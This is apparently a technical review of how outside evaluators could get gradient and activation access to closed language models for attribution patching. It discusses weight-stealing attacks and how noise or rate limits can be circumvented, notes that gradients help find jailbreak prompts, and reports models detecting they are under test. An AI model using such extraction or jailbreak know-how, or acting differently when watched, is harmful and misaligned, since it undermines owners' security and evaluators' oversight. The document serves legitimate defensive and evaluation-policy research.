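A newer argument for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but analysis of its activations found unspoken signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research asks for access to activations and for versions of the model that evaluators can steer, but not for gradients, which this kind of analysis doesn't need. *Expanding External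 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes gradients in its highest level of access.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lists gradients among the things evaluators should be able to use. Apollo Research reads this list as applying to a company's in-house evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reads it as applying to independent external ones. Either way, the Code requires such access only "as appropriate", so it doesn't guarantee gradients to anyone.

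### How pairs of vectors reveal a weight matrix

A linear layer computes y = xW, so a user who sees x and y for enough tokens can solve for W. For example, if an input of (1, 0) gives an output of (2, 1), and an input of (0, 1) gives (−1, 3), then these two outputs are the rows of W. Real inputs are less simple, but any linearly independent set works if it has as many inputs as x has entries.

Pairs of gradients also determine W, because the gradient at x is the gradient at y times the transpose of W. In the example, a gradient of (1, 0) at the output becomes (2, −1) at the input, which is the first column of W.

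The following counts for GPT-2 small come from this rule. They leave out the constants that some layers add, which would take one more token:

| Activations returned for the same tokens | Matrix they determine | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| One head's output and its contribution to the residual stream | The head's output matrix | 64 |
| Normalized attention input and one head's query | The head's query matrix | 768 |
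| Normalized MLP input and neurons before the non-linear function | First MLP matrix | 768 |
| Neurons after the non-linear function and MLP output | Second MLP matrix | 3,072 |

One 1,024-token prompt could supply enough pairs for the first three rows, and about three such prompts could supply enough for the last. Even for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, whose residual stream has 16,384 entries, about 16 such prompts could be enough for any matrix that reads from the stream.

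The first row is a particular problem for edge attribution patching, which uses each head's contribution to the residual stream. An interface that returned these contributions along with the head outputs would let users recover the output matrices almost immediately.

Bucknall and Trager say that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty", though they report no experiment. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction of the weights. They consider it less dangerous to share a small subset of the weights.

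### What researchers have reconstructed

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied services that explain a decision by returning the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, this gradient is the list of weights, so one request reveals the whole model.

They also give a method for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient of such a network stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and the jump at that point gives the neuron's weights, up to their sign. The method finds each jump by binary search along a line through the input space. The number of requests depends on the number of neurons, not the size of the input.

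Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' outputs and gradients. A copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient requests, compared with 1,000 requests for outputs alone. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of requests needed about tenfold. The experiments measured the copies' accuracy, not whether their weights matched the originals'.

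No one seems to have used gradients to reconstruct a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why earlier attacks of this kind don't scale. Language models are far larger, contain attention and normalization, and take tokens as input, so an attacker can't estimate gradients by changing the input slightly. An interface that returned gradients would remove the last of these obstacles, and one with hook sites inside the model would let an attacker work on one matrix at a time.

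Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of several commercial models from their outputs. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter vector, so the logits from many prompts have only as many independent directions as that vector has entries. In Pythia-1.4B, the number of directions stopped growing at 2,048, the length of that vector. The same calculation recovers the final layer's weight matrix up to an unknown transformation of the vector.

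Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let users raise the logits of chosen tokens. By pushing different tokens into the top five, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of logits. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final matrices of its ada and babbage models for about $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer, because the layers before it are not linear.

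Their reasoning also applies to the gradients that attribution patching uses. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the 768-number gradient at an MLP layer's output by the transpose of the second MLP matrix gives the layer's 3,072 neuron gradients. Neuron gradients from 768 suitable tokens would therefore determine that matrix up to an unknown transformation, even if the server returned nothing else. Withholding the values on one side of each matrix makes exact recovery harder but doesn't stop all leakage.

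### Jailbreaks, architecture and cost

Gradients with respect to the input also help attackers find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because they indicate which changes to a prompt are likely to bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. Casper and colleagues note that this works less smoothly for text than for images, since tokens can't change by small amounts. They add that some prompts found with the gradients of open models already work on closed ones. A closed model's own gradients would make the search more direct.

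An owner could refuse to return gradients at the token vectors. This would do little harm to attribution patching, because its estimates there are poor anyway. But gradients a layer or two later contain much of the same information, so the refusal would reduce the risk without removing it.

Even the shape of a response can be sensitive. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees pointed out that a full set of activations shows how many layers and heads a model has and how wide they are. OpenAI confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues had found for GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish the numbers. An owner could try to hide the architecture by labeling components with random codes, but the scores would then be of little use to a researcher, who wouldn't know which components were heads or which layer came first.

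Bucknall and Trager add that the cost of computation may deter owners, and that any new service gives attackers another way in. For attribution patching, the second copy of the model will probably cost more than the passes.

### What each safeguard would do to attribution patching

#### Vetted users

Bucknall and Trager propose giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, with an independent board deciding on each project. Casper and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where auditors see confidential records under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. They argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

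Vetting users doesn't change the calculation, so every version of attribution patching would still work. But fewer people could reproduce the results, and confidentiality terms might prevent a researcher from publishing which heads or layers mattered. Vetting also doesn't protect the model if someone steals an approved user's account.

#### Rate limits

A limit has to apply to tokens as well as requests, because one long prompt can supply as many pairs of vectors as dozens of short ones. A study with 100 prompts of 14 tokens each uses 1,400 tokens, which is more than enough to solve for a matrix with 768 inputs but far too few for one with 16,384. A strict limit could therefore allow a small study of a large model, but not the thousands of prompts that finding a stable circuit may require.

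Carlini and colleagues also point out that users can get around limits by opening several accounts, and that a threshold based on the model's width would reveal that width. If the interface returned each head's contribution separately, a few dozen tokens would reveal a head's output matrix, so any limit low enough to prevent this would be too low to be useful.

#### Rounding and noise

Adding random noise to the returned vectors makes the recovered weights less accurate, but an attacker can compensate by collecting more pairs. If the noise is independent, collecting four times as many pairs halves the error. Milli and colleagues tested a related defense, averaging the gradient over slightly altered inputs, and found that it gave practically no protection. Rounding has a similar weakness, because errors from different tokens partly cancel.

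Noise would also obscure the researcher's results. On the indirect object task, noise of 0.02 in each edge score would be more than twice the spread that Syed and colleagues found outside the known circuit, so the strongest edges would stay visible but most differences among the weak ones would be hidden. Averaging signed scores over many prompts would reduce the noise, but averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do, would still give an edge with no effect a score of about 0.016. The server would have to give identical requests identical noise, or users could remove it by averaging repeated requests.

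#### Scores in place of vectors

Ordinary attribution patching would work just as well if the server returned only scores, and the server has to help compute edge scores anyway. Returning only scores would also withhold most of the numbers an attacker needs to solve for a matrix.

Users could still recover gradients in two ways. A user who also had the activations could divide a neuron's score at one token by its activation difference. A user who could supply their own replacement activations could request the score for a change of 1 in a single entry, which equals the gradient for that entry. To prevent this, the server would have to withhold neuron activations and accept only replacements that came from real prompts.

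The main drawback is that users could no longer apply their own sparse autoencoders or try a correction that the owner hadn't implemented. It is unknown how much a large collection of scores would reveal about the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different forms of access on the risk of model theft as an open question.

#### Code on the owner's premises

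Researchers could instead bring their code to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices and compare them with the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. They also describe a remote version, where researchers write their code against a mock model they can fully access, then submit the code to run on the real one. For attribution patching, the mock could be a small open model whose hook sites have the same names as the real model's.

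On-site work keeps the most methods available, including repeated backward passes, altered gradient rules and second derivatives. The owner would check what leaves the building instead of restricting what the code can compute. But on-site work suits only a few people at a time, and the owner may see the researchers' prompts, which matters if the prompts are part of a confidential test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) looks at cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both sides.

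### What outsiders can get in late 2026

No developer of a closed model appears to offer outsiders activation gradients, whether through an API or a programme that researchers can apply to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) surveys what companies provided to safety researchers. Anthropic gave them API credits, typically worth $1,000, and had granted one Redwood Research researcher employee-level access. OpenAI had a public service for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Several other companies published weights, which let anyone compute gradients, but only for those models. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, mentions two newer programmes for cybersecurity work, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber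 Verification Program. It discusses them as ways to get models with fewer safeguards, which is different from access to a model's internals.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gives the deepest access that a company has announced. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR already had rules for handling confidential material, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality.

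The coverage doesn't mention gradients. METR's staff may be able to compute them with Anthropic's tools, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the model's architecture remains off limits. That would make attribution patching difficult, since even a list of hook sites discloses part of the architecture. METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI has also committed to hosting outside evaluators. The companies still control much of what those evaluators can see.

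Developers can access the activations and gradients of their own models. Anthropic has published circuit-tracing results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders can't repeat without that access. But published examples of gradient-based attribution on closed models are rare, and even Google DeepMind tested AtP\* on open models.

Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's internal evaluations relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. It cites Anthropic's internal evaluations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which involved reading activations and steering the models. In those cases, the rule would give outsiders activations and a way to change them, but not gradients.

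## Hook sites, caching and data volume for a closed-model interface

A model owner that agreed to give researchers gradients would still have to decide which passes the server runs, which values it returns and how long it keeps them. The following table lists what each method needs. "Both runs" means the runs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and "one run" means the run that receives the patch.

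| Method | Sites read | Gradients | Forward edits | Backward edits | Retained graph | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (AtP) | Any site, both runs | Same sites, one run | None | None | No | No |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Head and MLP contributions, both runs | Separate inputs of heads and MLP layers, one run | None | None | No | No |
| AtP\* | Queries, keys, values, head outputs and neurons, both runs | Values, head outputs and neurons, once per dropped layer | None | One layer's gradient set to zero in each pass | Yes | No |
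| Integrated gradients | As for AtP or EAP | Same sites, averaged over several runs | Mixed embeddings or activations | None | No | No |
| Feature attribution | The activation that the autoencoder reads, both runs | Same site, one run | None for single features, autoencoders in the model for circuits | Blocked at error terms for circuits | Only for connections between features | No |
| Altered backward rules (RelP, GIM) | As for AtP or EAP | Same sites, one run | None | New rules for some operations | No | No |
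| Hessian-vector correction | Sites to correct, both runs | Same sites, one run | Intermediate activations, if it takes several steps | None | Yes | Yes |
| Guided-AP | Heads or neurons, both runs | Same sites, one run | One changed activation per exact check | None | No | No |

Every method also needs forward edits if the researcher checks scores by activation patching, and the number of checks varies widely by task. To bring the average relative error below 1% in the Guided-AP tests on Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues had to check the 32 highest-scoring neurons per layer on subject–verb agreement, 2,416 on the indirect object task and 5,664 on factual completion. A low limit on patches per request would be enough only for subject–verb agreement.

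Second derivatives can come last. Only one method needs them, and exact checks usually correct the same scores with less computation.

### Hook sites in order of value

This example uses a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and, in each layer, 64 heads of size 128 and 28,672 neurons. It is about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, but for simplicity every head has its own key and value. The shapes below are for one layer and a prompt of T tokens, with the most valuable sites first.

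| Site | Shape | What a user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | T × 64 × 128 | Scores for heads, and the gradients that the attention corrections need |
| Queries, keys and values | T × 64 × 128 each | Whether a head matters for where it attends or for what it copies |
| Neurons, after the non-linear function | T × 28,672 | Everything smaller than a whole MLP layer |
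| Attention and MLP layer outputs | T × 8,192 each | The place where GradDrop sets gradients to zero |
| Residual stream | T × 8,192 | Steering vectors, and features of the stream |
| Split inputs | T × 192 × 8,192 for heads, T × 8,192 for the MLP | Scores for connections into a single query, key or value |
| Normalization divisors | T × 2 | A way to freeze the divisor by overwriting it |

This order favours sites that many methods use and where the estimates are accurate. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.1% for head outputs and 45.4% for the residual stream. The error for neurons after their non-linear function was about the same as for head outputs. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 45.6%. Researchers can often patch each of these larger sites exactly instead of estimating its effect.

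Head outputs take priority over queries because a query can be identical in both prompts, which makes its score zero even if the head copies important information. Kramár and colleagues included head outputs among their components partly for this reason.

### Sites that a client can calculate

The server doesn't have to return every site in the table. The residual stream after a layer is the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts. A client with the token vectors and all the attention and MLP outputs can therefore rebuild the stream at any point by addition. Addition leaves gradients unchanged, so the gradient at an attention or MLP output equals the gradient at the stream just after that output is added.

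Subtracting successive streams on the client to recover the layer outputs works badly at low precision. In bfloat16, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If an entry of the stream is 100 and a layer adds 0.2, the stored value stays at 100 and the subtraction gives zero. When a user wants both sites, the server should send the layer outputs and let the client add them.

A client can also get scores for whole layers by adding up the scores of heads or neurons, and it can compute the attention weights and their gradients from the vectors that AtP\* uses. It can compute the normalization divisor from the residual stream and a small constant that the owner can publish. The server has to supply only the split inputs and each head's contribution to the residual stream.

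Users also need a list of the sites' names and shapes. It should specify whether queries and keys are captured before or after any rotation and how many heads share each key. NNsight can already check the shapes and number formats in an experiment before sending it (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.). A closed model's owner could support the same check by publishing the list of sites.

### What to keep from each run

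The server has to save the activations at the requested sites from both the run that supplies the replacement values and the run that receives the patch. It needs to keep the full record only for the run that receives the patch, until the last backward pass. If the user wants the attention corrections, the server should also keep the queries and keys from both runs until it has calculated the changes in the attention weights.

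Several metrics can share one forward pass because the saved activations, and each operation's derivatives at those activations, don't depend on the metric. Changing from a logit difference to a log-probability only changes the gradient at the logits, where the backward pass starts. GradDrop's backward passes can also share one forward pass, since they all start with the same gradient and differ only in where the server sets it to zero.

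Integrated gradients can't share a forward pass in this way, because each mixture of the prompts produces different activations. But the server can add each run's gradients to a running total and delete that run's record before starting the next, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

After the backward passes, the server can delete the record, but it should keep the replacement activations until the user's session ends because the user will need them for exact checks, usually after looking at the scores. If a study replaces activations with averages instead of values from a second prompt, the server can save the averages once and reuse them for every prompt. Kramár and colleagues consider the AtP\* corrections suitable for this kind of patch too.

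### Recomputing instead of storing

The record for the backward pass is much larger than the activations at most individual sites. Suppose that for each layer it contains the vectors before and after both normalizations, the queries, keys, values and head outputs, and the neurons before and after their non-linear function:

8 × 8,192 + 2 × 28,672 = 122,880 numbers per token

A record covering 80 layers and 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number takes up 19.7 GB, even without attention weights. Four such records would almost fill an 80 GB GPU.

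The server can instead store only the input to each layer, which takes 1.3 GB in total. During the backward pass, it reruns the last layer from its stored input, carries the gradient back through that layer, deletes the layer's record and moves to the layer before. Only one layer's record, about 0.25 GB, is in memory at a time. This method, called activation checkpointing, is common in training and adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

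With GradDrop, the server would have to rerun many layers dozens of times if it ran the backward passes one after another. It can avoid this by carrying all the gradients back together. At each layer, it reruns the forward computation once, passes every gradient through, and adds one more gradient for the case where it drops that layer. The extra forward computation is therefore still only about one pass. The server carries at most 80 gradients through any layer, which take up another 1.3 GB at two bytes per number.

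The rerun must repeat any edits the user made to the original run, such as mixed embeddings or overwritten activations. Otherwise, the gradients would come from a different computation.

### How much data a request produces

The size of a returned tensor is

layers × tokens × numbers per token in one layer × bytes per number

All the head outputs on a 1,000-token prompt take up 80 × 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 GB. A client that calculates its own scores needs three tensors of this size, two for the activations and one for the gradient. The last column below assumes a connection of 60 MB per second, roughly the speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

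| Data | One tensor | Both activations and the gradient | Transfer time for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | 1.3 GB | 3.9 GB | 1.1 minutes |
| Neurons | 4.6 GB | 13.8 GB | 3.8 minutes |
| Attention weights | 10.2 GB | 30.7 GB | 8.5 minutes |
| Each head's contribution to the residual stream | 84 GB | 252 GB | 70 minutes |

Four-byte scores, one for each head and token, take up only 20 MB in total, which the same connection could transfer in about a third of a second. If the server subtracts the activations before sending them, it has to return two tensors instead of three. But the client could not then calculate sparse autoencoder features, because the encoder takes the original activations as input.

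Many experiments use much shorter prompts. For 15 tokens, the three head-output tensors total 59 MB. The size of an attention-weight tensor grows with the square of the prompt length, so at 4,000 tokens it would take 164 GB, compared with 5.2 GB for one head-output tensor.

The server can also skip every token before the prompts first differ, because the activations there are the same in both runs, which makes their scores zero.

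Returning scores saves much less for neurons than for heads. One score replaces the 128 numbers in a head's output at each token, but a neuron's activation is already a single number. A four-byte score for every neuron and token would take 9.2 GB, twice the size of the neuron activations. The server could add up each neuron's scores over the prompt, which would reduce the total to 9.2 MB, or return only the largest scores. The top 10,000 would take 80 KB, with four bytes for each score and four for its location.

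Edges raise a similar problem. This model has about 39.7 million edges between heads, MLP layers, the token vectors and the final output. Their scores take up 159 MB if they are summed over tokens, but 159 GB if each edge has a separate score for each of 1,000 tokens.

GradDrop adds the most data if the client calculates the scores. Eighty sets of gradients at the head outputs alone would take 105 GB, while the final scores would still take 20 MB.

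Feature attribution at one site requires less data. A researcher who applies an autoencoder to the residual stream at one layer needs only 49 MB for both activations and the gradient.

### Three ways to provide access

An owner could return tensors, calculate the scores on its own servers, or run the researcher's code next to the model.

| Design | What it supports | What it leaves out | What it discloses |
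|---|---|---|---|
| Return tensors | AtP, the attention corrections and features from the user's own autoencoder | Edges between heads, and any edit to a pass that the server doesn't offer | Activations and gradients, which can reveal weights |
| Return scores | Every method that the owner has implemented, including EAP and AtP\* | New methods and the user's own autoencoders | Scores, and the number and names of the components |
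| Run the researcher's code | All the methods, including new ones | Only operations that the owner blocks | Whatever the code can save, possibly including the weights |

Returned tensors are also enough for integrated gradients and altered backward rules if the server offers the necessary edits, and for Guided-AP if the server accepts a list of patches.

There is some direct evidence that calculating results on the server saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends the residual stream to the user for editing and then back to the server. The two systems took about the same time for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it edited the activations and calculated the metric on the server.

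Calculating edge scores can take a lot of computation, however. In the assumed model, the dot products for EAP take about 325 billion multiplications per token, roughly four to six times as many as a forward pass. Under Kramár and colleagues' formula, the query and key corrections would increase the multiplications for edges into queries and keys by a factor of about 136 at 1,000 tokens, equivalent to several hundred forward passes, but only 8 at 15 tokens. An owner could therefore offer corrected edge scores for short prompts and ordinary ones for long prompts.

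Running the researcher's code is the most flexible design, but NDIF would need changes before it could protect a closed model. Its users can work with a copy of the model's parameters, which stops them from altering the shared model but not from reading the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their approach while keeping parameters secret, but don't test this.

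The owner would have to block access to the parameters and review what the code returns, because limiting the size of the output would not be enough to protect the weights. An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix takes 134 MB at two bytes per weight. If each request could return 20 MB, just enough for one score per head and token, code with access to that matrix could copy it out in seven requests.

An API that returns scores seems the best starting point for most outside researchers. It supports all the established methods, keeps responses small and discloses less than the other designs. Researchers developing new methods need to run their own code, which makes more sense under the stricter arrangements that owners might use for vetted evaluators.

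### A sample request and reply

The following request asks for the score of every head on the prompts about John and Mary. The field names and results are invented.

```json
{
  "clean": "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to",
  "corrupted": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to",
  "add_start_marker": true,
  "patch": {"from": "clean", "into": "corrupted", "mode": "overwrite"},
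  "metric": {"position": 14, "logit_weights": {" Mary": 1, " John": -1}},
  "sites": [{"name": "head_output", "layers": "all", "heads": "all"}],
  "positions": [10, 11, 12, 13, 14],
  "backward": {"run": "corrupted", "rules": "ordinary"},
  "precision": "float32",
  "return": "signed_scores",
  "exact_checks": [{"layer": 20, "head": 7, "position": 10}],
  "gradient_test": {"layer": 20, "head": 7, "position": 10, "step": 0.1}
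}
```

The server could reply:

```json
{
  "token_count": 15,
  "first_changed_position": 10,
  "metric": {"clean": 3.0, "corrupted": -3.0},
  "gradients_from": "corrupted",
  "precision": "float32",
  "scores": {
    "file": "scores.bin",
    "axes": ["layer", "head", "position"],
    "shape": [80, 64, 5],
    "bytes": 102400
  },
  "exact_checks": [{"score": 0.400, "patched_metric": -2.690, "effect": 0.310}],
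  "gradient_test": {"minus": -3.0409, "plus": -2.9609, "slope": 0.400}
}
```

Many models use a special marker at the start of the text. If the server adds one at position 0, the name that changes is at position 10 and the final "to" is at position 14. A client that doesn't account for the marker would be off by one at every text position. The reply gives the token count and the first changed position so the client can detect this error.

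The request uses the logit difference as its metric. Kramár and colleagues point out that this metric depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks and may be unsuitable if several answers are plausible. The choice of metric can also affect how accurate the estimates are. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, read before their non-linear function, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33.3% with a single logit, 38.9% with a logit difference and 40.9% with a log-probability.

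**Patching mode.** The request specifies whether a patch overwrites the activation or adds the difference between the two runs to it. Both give the same result for a single patch. Zhang and colleagues add the difference, which preserves any change already caused by an earlier patch. In the small model where b = a² and the metric is a + 2b, suppose a user patches a from 1 to 1.2 and b from 1 to 1.44 in the same run. Overwriting sets b to 1.44, so the metric rises by 1.08. With addition, the change in a has already raised b to 1.44, and the patch adds another 0.44, so the metric rises by 1.96.

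**Precision.** The request uses 32-bit numbers because many effects are small. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32 bits even where other calculations used lower precision. Zhang and colleagues ran their models in 32 bits and turned off a GPU setting that speeds up multiplication by rounding the inputs.

Even 32-bit precision can affect a close comparison. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the logits in 64 bits from the same final activations, Guided-AP's reduction in error fell from 10.9% to 4.1% on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-14B, but only from 26.2% to 23.4% on factual completion in Gemma 2 9B. The reply should therefore state the precision the server used. Returning 32-bit tensors would double the sizes calculated above for two-byte numbers.

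### Testing the returned gradient

The `gradient_test` field asks for the same two-pass check that a user could run on NDIF. Let F(t) be the metric after adding t times the clean-minus-corrupted difference to one component's activation in the corrupted run. F(0) is the unpatched metric, F(1) is the metric after the full patch, and the slope of F at 0 is the attribution patching score. For a small step h, the slope is approximately

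(F(h) − F(−h)) / (2h)

With a step of 0.1, the numbers in the reply give (−2.9609 + 3.0409) / 0.2 = 0.400, which matches the score. If the server had mistakenly used the gradient from the clean run, the two values would usually differ. The server can run this test without returning the gradient, so the test also works when users receive only scores.

In bfloat16, a step of 0.1 would be too small here, because numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. Rounding would change the two metrics to −3.0469 and −2.9531, giving a slope of 0.47 instead of 0.40. A user unsure of the step size can repeat the test with half the step. An error caused by curvature should then fall to about a quarter of its size, while one caused by rounding may grow.

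One component's score tests the gradient in only one direction. To test the whole gradient vector, the user can replace the activation difference with a random vector and compare the measured slope with the dot product of that vector and the gradient. Repeating this at a few layers can help locate a fault. If the gradient is correct at layer 60 but wrong at layer 40, the fault is probably between them.

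Passing the test doesn't make the score a good estimate of the full patch. In the sample reply, the score is 0.400 but the true effect is 0.310. The same two runs also measure the curvature:

(F(h) + F(−h) − 2F(0)) / h² = −0.18

Adding half of this to the score gives 0.310. This is the same correction a Hessian-vector product would give, but it doesn't require second derivatives from the server. The corrected score equals the true effect only because the invented numbers follow a quadratic curve, and a single run with the full patch would have given the true effect directly.

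A correct gradient can fail the test when the backward rules are altered, because it is no longer the derivative of the ordinary forward pass. If a rule holds a value constant, such as a normalization divisor, the server should also hold it constant in the two test runs. Holding values constant isn't enough for rules that halve a gradient or change the softmax temperature. The owner can test the ordinary gradient first, then compare the altered version with a public implementation on a small open model.
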